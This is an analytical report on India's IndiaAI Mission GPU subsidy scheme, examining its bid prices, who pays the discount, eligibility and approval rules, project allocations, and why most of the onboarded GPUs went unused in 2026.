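Officials have compared the L1 prices with "market prices" since the first round. The ministry told parliament in February 2025 that the bids were 42 per cent below market on average, and 47 per cent below for the more powerful chips. The government's list of bids shows an 88 per cent discount for a server with eight H100 SXMs.

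The 88 per cent discount is based on an implausibly high market price. E2E Networks bid ₹170 an hour per H100, both for a single chip and for a set of eight. The Press Information Bureau gives the discount as 65 per cent for the single chip, using a market price of ₹480, and 88 per cent for the set, using a market price of ₹11,208.48, or about ₹1,400 per chip. A buyer would have little reason to pay ₹1,400 each for eight chips when a single one costs ₹480.

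The bidders supplied these market prices. Cyfuture's *AI Compute instances*, which appears to be part of the company's bid, has columns for the market price, the bid price and the web page where the company had published the price. The ₹11,208.48 probably began as AWS's list price. It also appears beside the eight-chip H100 PCIe machine, for which Locuz, an AWS partner, was the lowest bidder. Locuz's winning on-demand bids were all about 11 per cent below the stated market price, as one would expect from a reseller passing on a fixed discount.

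Cyfuture gave its own market price for eight H100s as ₹2,432 an hour, or ₹304 each, less than a quarter of the official figure. It offered IndiaAI 10 per cent off. That must have been its unsuccessful first-round bid, since the second-round rules barred bids above E2E's price. By May 2025 Cyfuture was offering the same kind of machine for ₹1,224, about half the market price it had given.

Current price lists are a better test. E2E Networks, one of the mission's providers, lists its prices for the public, before 18 per cent tax, in *GPU Cloud Pricing* (2026), a rate card from September. The portal rates below are the latest L1 prices.

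| GPU | Portal, on demand (₹) | E2E, on demand (₹) | E2E, long contract (₹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 44.86 | 49 | not listed |
| L40S | 67.50 | 102 | not listed |
| A100 (80 GB) | 135.90 | 189 | not listed |
| H100 | 153.00 | 362 | 155.90 |
| H200 | 140.00 | 436 | 189.20 |
| B200 | 290.70 | 671 | 290.00 |

Even before the subsidy, the portal charges 58 per cent less than E2E's on-demand price for an H100, 68 per cent less for an H200 and 8 per cent less for an L4. With a full subsidy, a user pays about a quarter of E2E's on-demand price for an H100. The start-up that wants eight H100s for a month would pay ₹18.15 lakh on E2E's monthly plan, against ₹4.63 lakh through the portal.

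The long-contract prices in the last column are close to the L1 prices. A customer who signs a long contract with E2E pays ₹155.90 an hour for an H100, less than ₹3 above the L1 price, and slightly less than the L1 price for a B200. In mid-2025 Yotta's cloud service charged the public ₹527 an hour for a B200 on demand and ₹307 on a three-year term, according to Shakti Cloud's *Transparent, Scalable Pricing for your AI Workloads*. Yotta's L1 bid at the time was ₹323. An official told Business Standard that L1 prices were much lower than GPU prices anywhere else, which was true of on-demand rental but not of long contracts. Through the portal, a small team can get roughly the long-contract price for a job of a few days, and the subsidy then lowers it further.

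E2E also rents spare H100s at a "spot" rate of ₹70, less than the subsidised ₹92. The company can take a spot GPU back at any time, so spot GPUs are risky for a long training run but acceptable for work that a team can stop and restart.

Comparisons with prices abroad are rougher. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reported that in January 2025 Vaishnaw compared the ₹115.85 average with a global rate of $2.50 to $3, or up to about ₹259. But his average included L4s and other small chips, while the global rate he used is closer to the price of an H100. E2E's ₹170 bid for an H100 was about a third below ₹259, so a user would pay less than half the global rate only with the subsidy.

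The website AI Tech Connect gives a deliberately rough estimate of about $3.50 an hour for an on-demand H100 from one of the largest cloud companies in 2026. E2E's own dollar price in September was $3.77, which suggests the estimate is about right. At E2E's exchange rate of ₹96 to the dollar, $3.50 is ₹336. The L1 price is less than half of that, and the subsidised price is just over a quarter. Smaller foreign clouds often charge less, so a team that shopped around would save less by using the portal.

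Some start-ups pay nothing for computing at first, so the portal's subsidised prices don't save them money during that time. Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures said in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that early-stage companies get cloud credits, so the cost of computing is not an issue in their first year. He thought the other half of the problem was getting hold of GPUs, and founders in the same article described waiting three or four months for chips they had ordered.

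### Who gives up the money?

The taxpayer's share of the saving depends on which market price is used for comparison. E2E's on-demand price for an H100 is ₹362 an hour. Under the scheme, the provider gives up ₹209 of that, the government pays ₹61 and the user pays ₹92, so the provider funds most of the discount. If the long-contract price of ₹155.90 is the fair comparison, the provider gives up less than ₹3 and the government funds nearly all of the discount.

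Most providers are probably somewhere in between. A long contract guarantees income for years, whereas the first three rounds of the tender guaranteed none, so a company that accepts the same price from the portal is taking a greater risk. Executives at some of the qualified bidders told TelecomLive they doubted the latest B200 price was sustainable. Bidders in the same round complained that costs were rising and contracts were too short to justify large investments, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. Companies have an interest in complaining during a tender, but the complaint is at least plausible, because E2E charges the public more than twice the L1 price for an on-demand B200.

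### Do foundation-model developers pay anything?

In mid-2025, Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the government would pay all the computing costs of start-ups training foundation models, and that the 40 per cent limit would apply only to other work, such as inference and specialised applications. The article attributed this to Moneycontrol, which had quoted an unnamed person familiar with the plan.

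The figures in the same article suggest that the ordinary rule applied to Sarvam. Its subsidy of ₹98.68 crore was almost exactly 40 per cent of the project's ₹246.71 crore cost, leaving about ₹148 crore that the subsidy did not cover.

The government probably pays that too, but as an investor. IndiaAI told applicants in its *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models* that support would begin with grants or compute credits, released as they reached milestones, and continue as "equity-based funding". Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reported that Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar had described the company's support as compute in exchange for equity. He was answering critics who asked why a company with taxpayers' support had not made its models open.

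The size of the government's expected stake fits this reading. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government would receive the stake in return for subsidised computing, through convertible instruments that turn into shares later. At the article's $1.5 billion valuation of Sarvam, 1 to 2 per cent would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The unsubsidised ₹148 crore is about $15 million.

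On this reading, the "100 per cent subsidy" is a 40 per cent subsidy and a 60 per cent investment. The start-up pays no cash for its approved GPU time but gives up a small stake in the company. The government could recover some of its money if the company does well, which makes the deal better for taxpayers than the headlines suggested.

The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 paper said that start-ups building models could have "up to 25%" of their compute costs met through a mix of grants and equity. That is less than the ordinary subsidy, and the paper did not explain the difference. The figure may reflect different terms for companies selected later, or it may be a mistake.

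Developers would still have other costs even if GPU time were free. Soket AI, one of the first four start-ups chosen to build foundation models, asked the government for a ₹14.5 crore grant as well as GPUs. Its founder, Abhishek Upperwal, said in Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* that the company would still need a lot of money to prepare its training data.

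## Who can get GPU time, and what are the 190 projects?

Researchers, start-ups, small firms, students and government bodies in India can apply for GPU time on the compute portal. IndiaAI approves small requests automatically and sends larger ones to a committee that decides once a month. By March 2026, IndiaAI had approved 190 projects, and government bodies ran 78 of them, more than any other group. But most of the subsidy has gone to a few teams building foundation models.

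### Who qualifies?

A researcher or university teacher has to meet one of three academic criteria that IndiaAI lists on the portal: an h-index of at least 5, at least 150 citations in total, or a paper in an AI or related journal with an impact factor above 2.5. An h-index of 5 means five of the researcher's papers have at least five citations each. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year.

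Most established professors would pass. People who have just finished a doctorate may struggle, partly because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which have no impact factor. A strong conference paper helps only once other researchers have cited it. The portal seems to have easier conditions for early-stage researchers, who need a research profile and some experience in AI or a related field. However, early-stage researchers ran only four of the 190 projects.

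A start-up needs recognition from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT). According to the portal, companies up to ten years old with a turnover of no more than ₹100 crore can get it, usually within two working days. The start-up must also have experience in AI, and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue (about $52,000 at ₹96 to the dollar) or ₹1 crore in funding. These minimums keep out people with an idea but no customers or investors, and give some assurance that the company can pay its share. Eight H100s for a month would cost about ₹5.3 lakh after the full subsidy, more than a tenth of the minimum annual revenue.

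Another set of conditions requires four years' experience in AI and a letter from IndiaAI's chief executive or a senior civil servant. It probably applies to early-stage start-ups that fall short of the financial minimums. If so, these start-ups need an official to vouch for them. Small firms that are not start-ups can apply too.

Students need either an IndiaAI fellowship or both an AI project and a suitable academic background. Government bodies appear to have the easiest route, which is a letter from a director or another authorised officer.

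### From login to approval

Before the portal opened in March 2025, people asked for GPU time by emailing the ministry, according to a newspaper article on the digital newsstand Magzter. Applicants now log in with a government digital identity such as DigiLocker, fill in a registration form and upload proof that they are eligible. Officials then check the documents, but IndiaAI's FAQ for applicants lists no deadline for this.

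A registered user submits a project proposal explaining the technical approach and expected impact, along with a draft bill based on the portal's prices. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours are approved automatically. Larger requests go to the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee (PMEC).

A start-up that wants eight H100s for 30 days needs 5,760 GPU-hours, so it has to go to the committee. For 26 days, it would need 4,992, which is under the 5,000 limit for automatic approval.

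The limit for automatic approval is set in GPU hours, regardless of the chip's price. At the latest prices, a user could get automatic approval for just under 5,000 hours on B200s, with a subsidy of up to ₹5.8 lakh. A start-up that wants to run a chatbot on a single L4 all year needs 8,760 hours, so it must apply to the committee, even though its subsidy could not exceed ₹1.6 lakh. A limit in rupees would have better matched the committee's scrutiny to the amount of public money involved.

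### How long does a large request take?

Users should submit large requests between the 1st and the 25th of the month. The committee publishes its list of approved users on the 10th of the following month, or the next working day, so the wait depends mostly on when the proposal is ready.

| Proposal ready on | Decision due on | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February (not a leap year) | 10 March | 13 days |
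| 25 July | 10 August | 16 days |
| 1 July | 10 August | 40 days |
| 26 July | 10 September | 46 days |

The shortest possible wait is 13 days and the longest is 46, or 48 if the 10th falls on a Saturday. Missing the July window by a day adds a month. These waits do not include the time officials take to verify a new user.

The calendar may affect small requests as well. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, describes the automatic approvals as monthly, but IndiaAI's instructions don't make clear whether the window applies to these approvals.

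An approval lapses if the user doesn't start using the GPUs within 30 calendar days. This stops people from holding GPUs they don't need, but it is strict for a team that is still preparing its data or raising money for its share of the bill. Suppose the committee approves a project on 10 September and the team hasn't started by 10 October. If the team has to apply again, it can do so by 25 October and get an answer on 10 November, two months after its first approval.

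A wait of two to six weeks is normal for a university group planning a year's research, but it is more of a problem for a start-up that needs to fix a model for a customer. The start-up can rent from a commercial cloud immediately, at two to four times the price for most of the chips it is likely to want.

### Who runs the 190 projects?

Prasada's reply in March 2026 divided the projects into six groups, according to IANS.

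| Group | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government entities | 78 | 41% |
| Start-ups and small firms | 46 | 24% |
| Early-stage start-ups | 30 | 16% |
| Academia and researchers | 27 | 14% |
| Students | 5 | 3% |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 | 2% |
| Total | 190 | 100% |

Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects, companies of all kinds ran 76, and universities, researchers and students together ran 36, although ministers usually present the portal as a service for start-ups and academia. The easy entry requirements and their own funding probably help government bodies. They pay their share of the bill from public money, and the subsidy is public money too, so taxpayers cover the whole cost of their GPU time.

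There are only five student projects, although the mission supports 13,500 students in other ways. Many of those students may use GPUs through a supervisor's project. Others are undergraduates on taught courses who don't need a data-centre GPU. But a student who applies alone must pay at least 60 per cent of the bill, which could easily come to lakhs of rupees for a serious training job.

### From ₹284 to ₹247 crore

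IndiaAI's public register of allocations, *Number of Our Users*, has columns for the applicant, organisation, number and type of GPUs, provider, bill, subsidy and project length. It has no column for the project's purpose, so an outsider can see that a government office has 12 GPUs but not what they are for.

A 2025 news report, which survives as a repost on a phone maker's forum under the title *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, lists some entries from the register. In the smallest, an early-stage researcher received one A100 for a project costing ₹284, and the government paid ₹113.60 of that. A start-up founder got an H100 for ₹341.20 with no subsidy, which is exactly the price of two hours on an H100 and a gigabyte of storage at first-round rates. These users were most likely trying out the service.

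Several government projects were much larger. One government user received more than ₹11 crore in subsidies across several allocations of H100s and H200s from NxtGen. A single allocation of 12 GPUs cost over ₹1.06 crore, enough to run 12 H200s for almost nine months at the on-demand rate. One government project with a known purpose is Bhashini, which works on translation and has 200 H100s from Yotta.

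Sarvam AI had by far the largest allocation, 4,096 H100s from Yotta for training a foundation model. Its bill was ₹246.71 crore, compared with the researcher's ₹284. At the time of the report, IndiaAI had allocated 4,423 GPUs in total, so all the other recipients had 327 between them.

IndiaAI has since approved more model developers, but the subsidy is still concentrated. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) found that over 85 per cent of more than ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies had gone to Indian generative AI models, including those of Sarvam and BharatGen. This money must have been allocated rather than "disbursed", as the think tank puts it, because IndiaAI had received only about ₹401 crore for the entire mission by 9 February 2026. IndiaAI's register later showed total allocations of ₹1,326 crore.

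That left roughly ₹165 crore for all the other projects. This concentration is not a failure in itself, because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, while a project that adapts an existing one may need eight. But the table of 190 projects shows which ones were approved, with very little information on how the computing was divided among them.

### 237 projects and a puzzling number of hours

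IndiaAI had approved 237 projects by 22 July 2026, when New Kerala carried a report of Vaishnaw's answer to parliament. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* says Prasada gave the same number on 6 August. IndiaAI had approved 47 more projects in about four months, or about 12 a month. Approvals have slowed a little from the first-year average of about 15 a month, even though the portal now offers more GPUs.

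Both answers also gave a total of 93.18 lakh sanctioned GPU-hours, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Sarvam got its 4,096 GPUs for six months, according to a MediaNama report cited by veda.ng. That comes to about 179 lakh GPU-hours, almost twice the total for all 237 projects. The six-month figure is probably right, because it puts Sarvam's bill at about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the portal's price for an H100.

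The subsidies do not match the published hours either. If the ₹1,326 crore on the register paid for 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, the government would be paying more than ₹1,400 an hour, over four times the full price of a B200. The hours may leave out the foundation-model teams, whom IndiaAI chose through a separate call for proposals. But even the ₹165 crore that remained for other projects in February would come to ₹177 an hour, more than the full price of an H100. The published hours are either too low or count something narrower than "sanctioned" suggests, so dividing them by 237 gives a poor estimate of a typical project's GPU time.

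### 197 users or 300?

The number of users is also uncertain. The portal's home page showed 197 "end users" in mid-2026, while Takshashila had put the number at just over 300 in February.

According to veda.ng, a ministry answer to the Rajya Sabha on 13 February 2026, six days after Takshashila's article, listed beneficiaries by category. The categories add up to 305, close to Takshashila's figure, but the website warns that they may overlap. For example, a start-up building a foundation model could be counted both as a start-up and as a model developer. Takshashila's figure could have the same flaw if the think tank added up an earlier list of this kind.

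The portal's figure of 197 is close to the 190 projects in March and below the 237 in July. It may be a count of users with approved projects that IndiaAI had not recently updated. It could also count each user once, including those with several projects, such as the government user with NxtGen.

Neither figure shows how many people work on the GPUs. The register lists Sarvam's 4,096 H100s under its co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, so a single entry can represent a whole company. Users were running only about a fifth of the GPUs in early 2026. A few hundred approved users could use all 38,000 if enough of them were training large models, but most are not.

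### What do users complain about?

Akshita Singh interviewed executives and researchers for *India's AI compute race* (Business Standard, 2026), and several wanted access they could plan around. The price itself is rarely the main complaint, but Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, said short contracts and uncertain prices were major concerns for start-ups. Companies that sell AI services often promise customers a fixed price for a long period, so they have to absorb any rise in their own computing costs during that time.

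Kate also said that a "seven-day lease cap" made fine-tuning risky. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised data, and a large job can take longer than a week. A team can save its progress and continue later, but only if it gets GPUs again.

The seven-day cap cannot apply to everyone, because Sarvam's allocation was for six months and the portal lists rates for one, six and twelve months. IndiaAI's published procedure does not mention the cap, so a particular provider may have imposed it, or it may apply only to some small jobs. Kate also told Singh that the scheme typically covers 40 to 60 per cent of costs, but the official maximum is 40 per cent, so some details of Kate's account may be wrong. Outlook Respawn's *India’s GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) repeated the claim of a seven-day limit three weeks later, along with complaints about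 eligibility rules and uncertain renewals. It named no founder who had run into the limit, so it adds little to Kate's account.

The way start-ups want to use the GPUs helps explain the complaint about planning. Kate estimated that over 60 per cent of those requesting access want GPUs for inference, although training still uses about 80 per cent of the hours. A time-limited grant suits a training job, which has an end date, but a company with a chatbot has to keep it running for customers and needs to know that the GPUs will still be available next month at a price it can afford.

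Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, argued that a purely first-come-first-served system would favour institutions whose staff already know how to write proposals. PMEC decides requests in monthly batches, so applying early in the month should bring no advantage. But large universities still have an advantage over five-person start-ups, which usually have no one to write proposals.

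Subbarao also cited past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer, and said the mission had not completely solved the problem of running reliable computing for researchers. AIRAWAT is separate from the private clouds on the portal, so its record is weak evidence about them. IndiaAI's rules require providers to meet agreed standards of availability and direct users with problems to the provider's support desk.

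The think tank Takshashila sees the approval process as the problem. It argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, because cheap GPU time is limited and officials have to vet applicants. It also criticises fixed quotas and a limited choice of GPUs. The complaint about choice is unconvincing, as the providers list 13 types of chip from five designers. With so many GPUs idle, scarcity is a weaker reason for strict vetting, though officials still have reason to check how applicants will use public money.

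The approval process probably explains only part of the low use. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) blamed slow allocation, the long time it took to get GPUs running, and users' lack of money. Faster approvals would not help a start-up that cannot pay its 60 per cent share of the cost.

Officials have mostly described the problem as weak demand. Their main response so far is a plan to buy five years of GPU time in the newest bidding round. An official told Business Standard that the government would pass on the time to start-ups, researchers and others "as and when they apply for it". This could still help users, because IndiaAI could offer longer and more predictable terms if it already owned the hours. But the official presented the change as a way to help providers attract investors, and did not mention longer leases or faster committee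 decisions.

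## How many of the GPUs are being used?

About a fifth of the GPUs were in use in early 2026, when the Economic Times reported on a letter from IndiaAI to the cloud companies. The companies had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, or 38 per cent, and users were running 7,418, or 22 per cent. No later count of GPUs in use seems to have appeared.

veda.ng, which gives the fullest account of the letter, treats the figures as press reports until MeitY confirms them. But they reportedly come from the organisation that runs the scheme, and it had little reason to understate its own success. Other articles repeat the finding without confirming it independently. The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn’t*, for example, says that more than three-quarters of the mission's GPUs are unused, and cites the same Economic Times report.

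Tarry Singh, who runs an AI consultancy, complained in *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (July 2026) that IndiaAI had promised usage reports for the "next quarter" but hadn't published any. He argued that without them, neither the government nor its critics could say whether the scheme was supporting a lot of Indian AI work or mostly holding chips in reserve. If the Economic Times described the letter correctly, IndiaAI already had the data.

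### Where the idle GPUs were

Of the committed GPUs, 25,681 were idle. About four-fifths of these, 20,461, were idle because IndiaAI had not assigned them to anyone. The other 5,220 had been assigned to users who weren't running them. Users were running 59 per cent of the GPUs they had been assigned.

The letter's total is about 5,100 below the 38,231 onboarded GPUs that IANS (2026) reported later that month. It is closer to the 34,381 from before the third bidding round, so it may exclude that round's chips. Using the larger total changes the share little, since 7,418 is 19 per cent of it.

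What IndiaAI meant by "utilised" matters more. It could mean that a user had switched a GPU on and was paying for it, or that the GPU was doing calculations when somebody checked. The second definition would give a lower number, because a rented GPU is often idle until it receives data or instructions from its user. Even a busy H100 sustains only about 40 per cent of its rated speed in training.

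### Why are other counts higher?

In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution put the number of GPUs "in use" at 15,114, about twice the figure in the letter. It probably counted assigned GPUs, since its total is 38 per cent of the roughly 40,000 GPUs it said were on offer, the same percentage that the letter gives for assigned GPUs. Its total is still about 2,500 higher than the letter's count of assigned GPUs, possibly because it included projects that had ended or providers that the letter left out.

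The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), part of the Indian Institute of Science, reports an even higher number from the compute portal, which showed that IndiaAI had allocated 22,754 GPUs with ₹439.63 crore in subsidies by November 2025. That would be two-thirds of the GPUs on the panel at the time. If users held all of these GPUs at once, the number they held would have had to fall by almost half in about four months.

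More likely, the portal adds up every allocation, including those that have ended, so a GPU rented by three users in turn counts three times. The subsidy gives a rough idea of how long the allocations lasted. If it covered 40 per cent of the bills, the bills came to ₹1,099 crore, or about ₹4.8 lakh per GPU. That is enough to rent an H100 for a little over four months at the portal's on-demand price. Many of the allocations in the November total would therefore have ended by March.

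| Date | Figure | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 22,754 GPUs | Centre for Society and Policy, from the portal | All allocations so far, including finished ones |
| February 2026 | 15,114 GPUs | Takshashila Institution | GPUs assigned to users |
| March 2026 | 12,638 GPUs | Economic Times | GPUs assigned to users |
| March 2026 | 7,418 GPUs | Economic Times | GPUs that users were running |

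### What do 93.18 lakh GPU-hours amount to?

The government reports that by July 2026 it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, enough to run about 1,060 GPUs continuously for a year. The 38,231 onboarded GPUs could supply 33.5 crore (335 million) GPU-hours in a year, so the sanctioned hours are less than 3 per cent of one year's capacity.

The total of 93.18 lakh GPU-hours must leave out a lot of computing. If it were complete, the scheme would have been almost unused. But the 7,418 GPUs that users were running in early 2026 would reach that total in 52 days, and the portal had been open for about 16 months. Sarvam's reported grant alone is nearly twice as large.

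The total most likely excludes the grants to teams building foundation models. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that Prasada's August reply listed 20 foundation-model proposals separately from the 237 projects with subsidised computing. The separate listing is consistent with this, but neither minister is reported to have said so, and no other official statement appears to settle it. IndiaAI may also have counted some hours per machine instead of per GPU, since the portal prices an eight-GPU server by the hour. That would help explain why the subsidies for the smaller projects looked too large for the published hours.

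The subsidies give a rough estimate of the true total of GPU-hours. IndiaAI had allocated ₹1,326 crore by about May 2026. If that money covered 40 per cent of the cost of H100s at the on-demand price, it would support about 21.7 crore GPU-hours. If it covered the whole cost, as the government reportedly planned for some model builders, it would support about 8.7 crore. Even the lower figure is nine times the official one, and would keep about 9,900 GPUs running for a year, a quarter of the 38,231.

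However, this estimate covers computing granted, not computing used. Some of it was for work that teams had yet to start, and some of that work may never happen. The official count of sanctioned hours has the same limitation, because it includes all the hours that projects are allowed to use, whether or not they use them.

### Were the GPUs ready?

Late installation, one of the causes telecomlive listed, was probably important in early 2026. If the number of installed GPUs had still been 17,300, as in June 2025, users would have been running 43 per cent of them and IndiaAI would have assigned 73 per cent. These are the most favourable estimates, and they are probably too high, because the first-round companies had until August 2025 to finish installing.

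The largest known delay was at Yotta, whose 8,192 B200s were not due until January 2026. If none of them was ready when IndiaAI wrote the letter, they made up 40 per cent of the GPUs without a user. Excluding them raises the share in use to only 30 per cent and leaves more than 12,000 GPUs without a user.

Providers also had to connect their machines to the portal so that users could book them. In mid-2025 CtrlS had not started this work and Jio had not finished it, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. So a GPU could be running in a data centre but unavailable through the scheme.

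Late installation cannot be the whole explanation for the low use, because delays should matter less as time passes. In October 2026, nine months after the B200s were due, a senior official was still complaining to Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India".

### Did slow approvals keep people away?

The Takshashila Institution blamed the approval process for the low use but gave no data on rejected or delayed applications. IndiaAI doesn't seem to publish any such data.

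The rules may be stricter than the portal's instructions suggest. The Centre for Society and Policy, drawing on IndiaAI's policy for users, reports that automatic approval applies only to unsubsidised requests for up to 50 GPUs, and that anyone who wants the subsidy must go to PMEC, the monthly committee. If that is right, a start-up can't avoid the monthly wait by asking for slightly less than 5,000 hours, unless it pays the full price.

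PMEC judges projects on their clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience, according to the same brief. Those are reasonable tests for public money, but a company that wants to run an ordinary customer-service chatbot could struggle to show national importance. The consultant Abhijeet Kate estimates that chatbots and similar services make up much of the demand.

But the wait is too short to explain most of the idle GPUs. At 15 approvals a month and an average wait of six weeks, about 22 projects would be in the queue at any time. IndiaAI had assigned an average of about 67 GPUs to each of its 190 approved projects, and a few very large projects raise that average. Even at 67 GPUs each, the queued projects would need only about 1,500 GPUs, while 20,461 had no user.

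Slow approvals could do more damage by discouraging people from applying. A team that needs a GPU this week will rent one elsewhere, and IndiaAI will have no record of a delayed application. This effect could be large, but the published figures can't show it.

### Can users afford their share?

Even with the full subsidy, one H100 running all year costs the user about ₹8 lakh. A start-up with ₹50 lakh in annual revenue, the minimum for the ordinary start-up route, would spend all of it on six H100s. IndiaAI would need more than 3,000 such start-ups, each spending all its revenue on computing, to use the GPUs that had no user in early 2026.

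The cost seems most likely to deter universities and students. In November 2025, the Centre for Society and Policy counted 97 researchers, students and IndiaAI fellows among the portal's users. Companies and government bodies together also had 97 users. But the academic group had only 36 of the 190 projects in March 2026, while companies and government bodies had 154. Some academics may have registered and then found that they couldn't pay. It's also possible that some had short projects that had already finished, or that the March figures, which came from a minister, left out small requests.

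Cost does not fully explain why GPUs are going unused. Government bodies and foundation-model builders have the least trouble paying, and they probably hold most of the assigned GPUs. Lower prices would help small teams, but it would take far more of these teams to use tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Does the portal have the wrong chips?

Subbarao, of the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh that a large share of the available GPUs are better suited to inference than to training the most advanced models. But the mission's list of providers shows that 87 per cent of its chips are of types that can train large models. Subbarao may have been thinking of the many holdings that are too small for a large training run.

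The opposite mismatch, too few small chips, can't explain much idleness either. Kate's description of demand suggests such a shortage, since most start-ups want inference, and Nvidia's L4 and L40S, the smaller chips that suit it, make up only about 8 per cent of the list. But a start-up that can't get an L4 can run its chatbot on a single H100, at a higher price.

Google's Trilliums are a better example of chips that users might avoid, because they need different software from Nvidia's. The list now includes about 5,500 of them, 12 per cent of the total. But the scheme had only 1,050 in early 2026, so they had little to do with the low use that the Economic Times reported.

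### Is there enough demand?

Weak demand best explains the evidence from autumn 2026. Most of the machines should have been running by then, but an official with access to the scheme's records still described uptake as too low. Demand appears weak outside the portal too. The Ken reports that GPU use at E2E Networks, one of the mission's providers, had "fall[en] sharply in recent quarters". E2E's commercial customers don't need a committee's approval, so approvals alone can't explain that fall.

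Competition is part of the reason. The Ken writes that free cloud credits that come with venture capital draw many start-ups to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so some of the demand the mission expected goes to foreign companies instead.

On 5 February 2026 Raghav Chadha, an opposition MP, told the upper house that India's AI ambitions were limited most by a lack of computing, especially GPUs, not money or talent. Free Press Journal's *'GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion'* reports that he blamed rising prices and problems in the global supply chain. Investors also expect demand for computing to grow. In February the cloud start-up Neysa raised $1.2 billion, half of it debt, and plans to buy about 20,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Ken.

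India can have a shortage of GPUs, as Chadha says, while some of the mission's GPUs sit idle. Chadha was comparing India with other countries, and by that measure India has very few GPUs. The number idle on the portal depends on how many people can use them now on the scheme's terms. A company that wants several thousand connected GPUs for a year may find no group that large available, even while hundreds of small groups are idle.

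The government says it is building capacity ahead of demand. Its Digital India summary says that demand for GPUs has risen along with India's data centres and cloud services, but gives no figure for use of the portal. Abhishek Singh's estimate that India will need at least 100,000 GPUs assumes mass use of AI services. According to Convergence Now, he said in March 2026 that the government would fund inference in farming, education and health care.

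This is a reasonable argument for having some spare capacity, since buying and installing GPUs takes months, but a weaker one for leaving three-quarters of them unused. GPUs lose value quickly, and one that sits idle for two years will be well behind the newest chips by the time anyone uses it. Public services could provide the steady demand that the portal lacks, but only once ministries have working applications and budgets to run them.

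### Why would an assigned GPU stand idle?

The 5,220 GPUs that had a user but weren't running are easier to explain. An AI team prepares data, trains a model, tests it and often goes back to fix the data, and it needs far more GPUs for training than for the other stages. A team that has enough GPUs for its busiest week will leave some unused in other weeks. Outlook Respawn cites an industry rule of thumb that renting is cheaper than owning for anyone who keeps a GPU busy less than 40 per cent of the time, which suggests that such gaps are common.

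Large projects also start in stages. In June 2025, 2,592 of Sarvam's H100s were still in testing, half the number of GPUs that the whole scheme reported as idle the following March. Yotta also kept spare GPUs for Sarvam, because GPUs fail during long training runs and a stopped run is expensive.

IndiaAI presumably also counts GPUs as assigned during the 30 days that new users have to start using them. Some of the 5,220 were probably in that period, and others may have been assigned to users who couldn't pay or had lost interest. The letter's figures, as the press reported them, don't separate these cases, so they don't show how much of the gap was normal.

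### How busy are India's public supercomputers?

India's older public computers are busier than the mission's GPUs. Kunal Tyagi, an associate at the consulting firm Koan Advisory Group, puts average use of earlier public facilities at 65 to 70 per cent in *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* (2026). For GPUs in the national supercomputing centres, Tyagi gives about 60 per cent in 2023 and 57 per cent in 2024. Tyagi presents these figures as disappointing, but they are all well over twice the mission's 22 per cent.

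The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mission. A supercomputing centre normally measures use of machines that are running, whereas the mission's 22 per cent is a share of all the GPUs companies have promised. Using the June 2025 count of installed GPUs raises the mission's rate to 43 per cent, which is still lower than the supercomputers' rate. The supercomputers also usually run jobs from a queue, so when one job ends, the next user's job can begin. The portal reserves particular GPUs for each user for a period, and nobody else can use them if that user isn't ready.

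Scale also matters. The National Supercomputing Mission had 34 machines by March 2025, according to the Centre for Society and Policy, and placed them in universities and laboratories where researchers already worked. IndiaAI offered tens of thousands of GPUs within about a year, and many of its intended users had never trained a model.

Tyagi uses the supercomputer figures to argue that the state should rent computing for start-ups and researchers rather than try to own it, because companies buy GPUs when they have customers, and GPUs without customers sit idle. The mission already rents. Its experience suggests that renting does not create customers either, though in the first three bidding rounds it meant that taxpayers did not pay for idle machines.

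### What happens to the unused GPUs?

GPUs that the mission's users aren't using may still be in use by others. Several providers also sell computing to commercial customers, as do Amazon and Google, whose clouds supply the resellers. The 22 per cent is therefore the share of the offered capacity that the mission's users have taken up. Total use of the GPUs was probably higher, but nobody has published a figure for it.

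GPU owners have good reason to look for other customers. E2E would earn as much by renting out an H100 at its public on-demand price for 42 per cent of the time as by renting it to the mission's users all the time.

In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government was likely to encourage providers to rent spare GPUs to customers anywhere in the world. The providers had asked for this, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. Providers would have to charge foreign customers more than the L1 price.

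Foreign customers could reduce the waste, but the official count could then overstate how many GPUs are available to Indian users. If a company signs a one-year contract with a foreign customer, an Indian start-up can't use those GPUs that year, even if the mission still counts them among its 38,000. The officials did not say whether Indian users would have priority, or how quickly a company would have to take its GPUs back.

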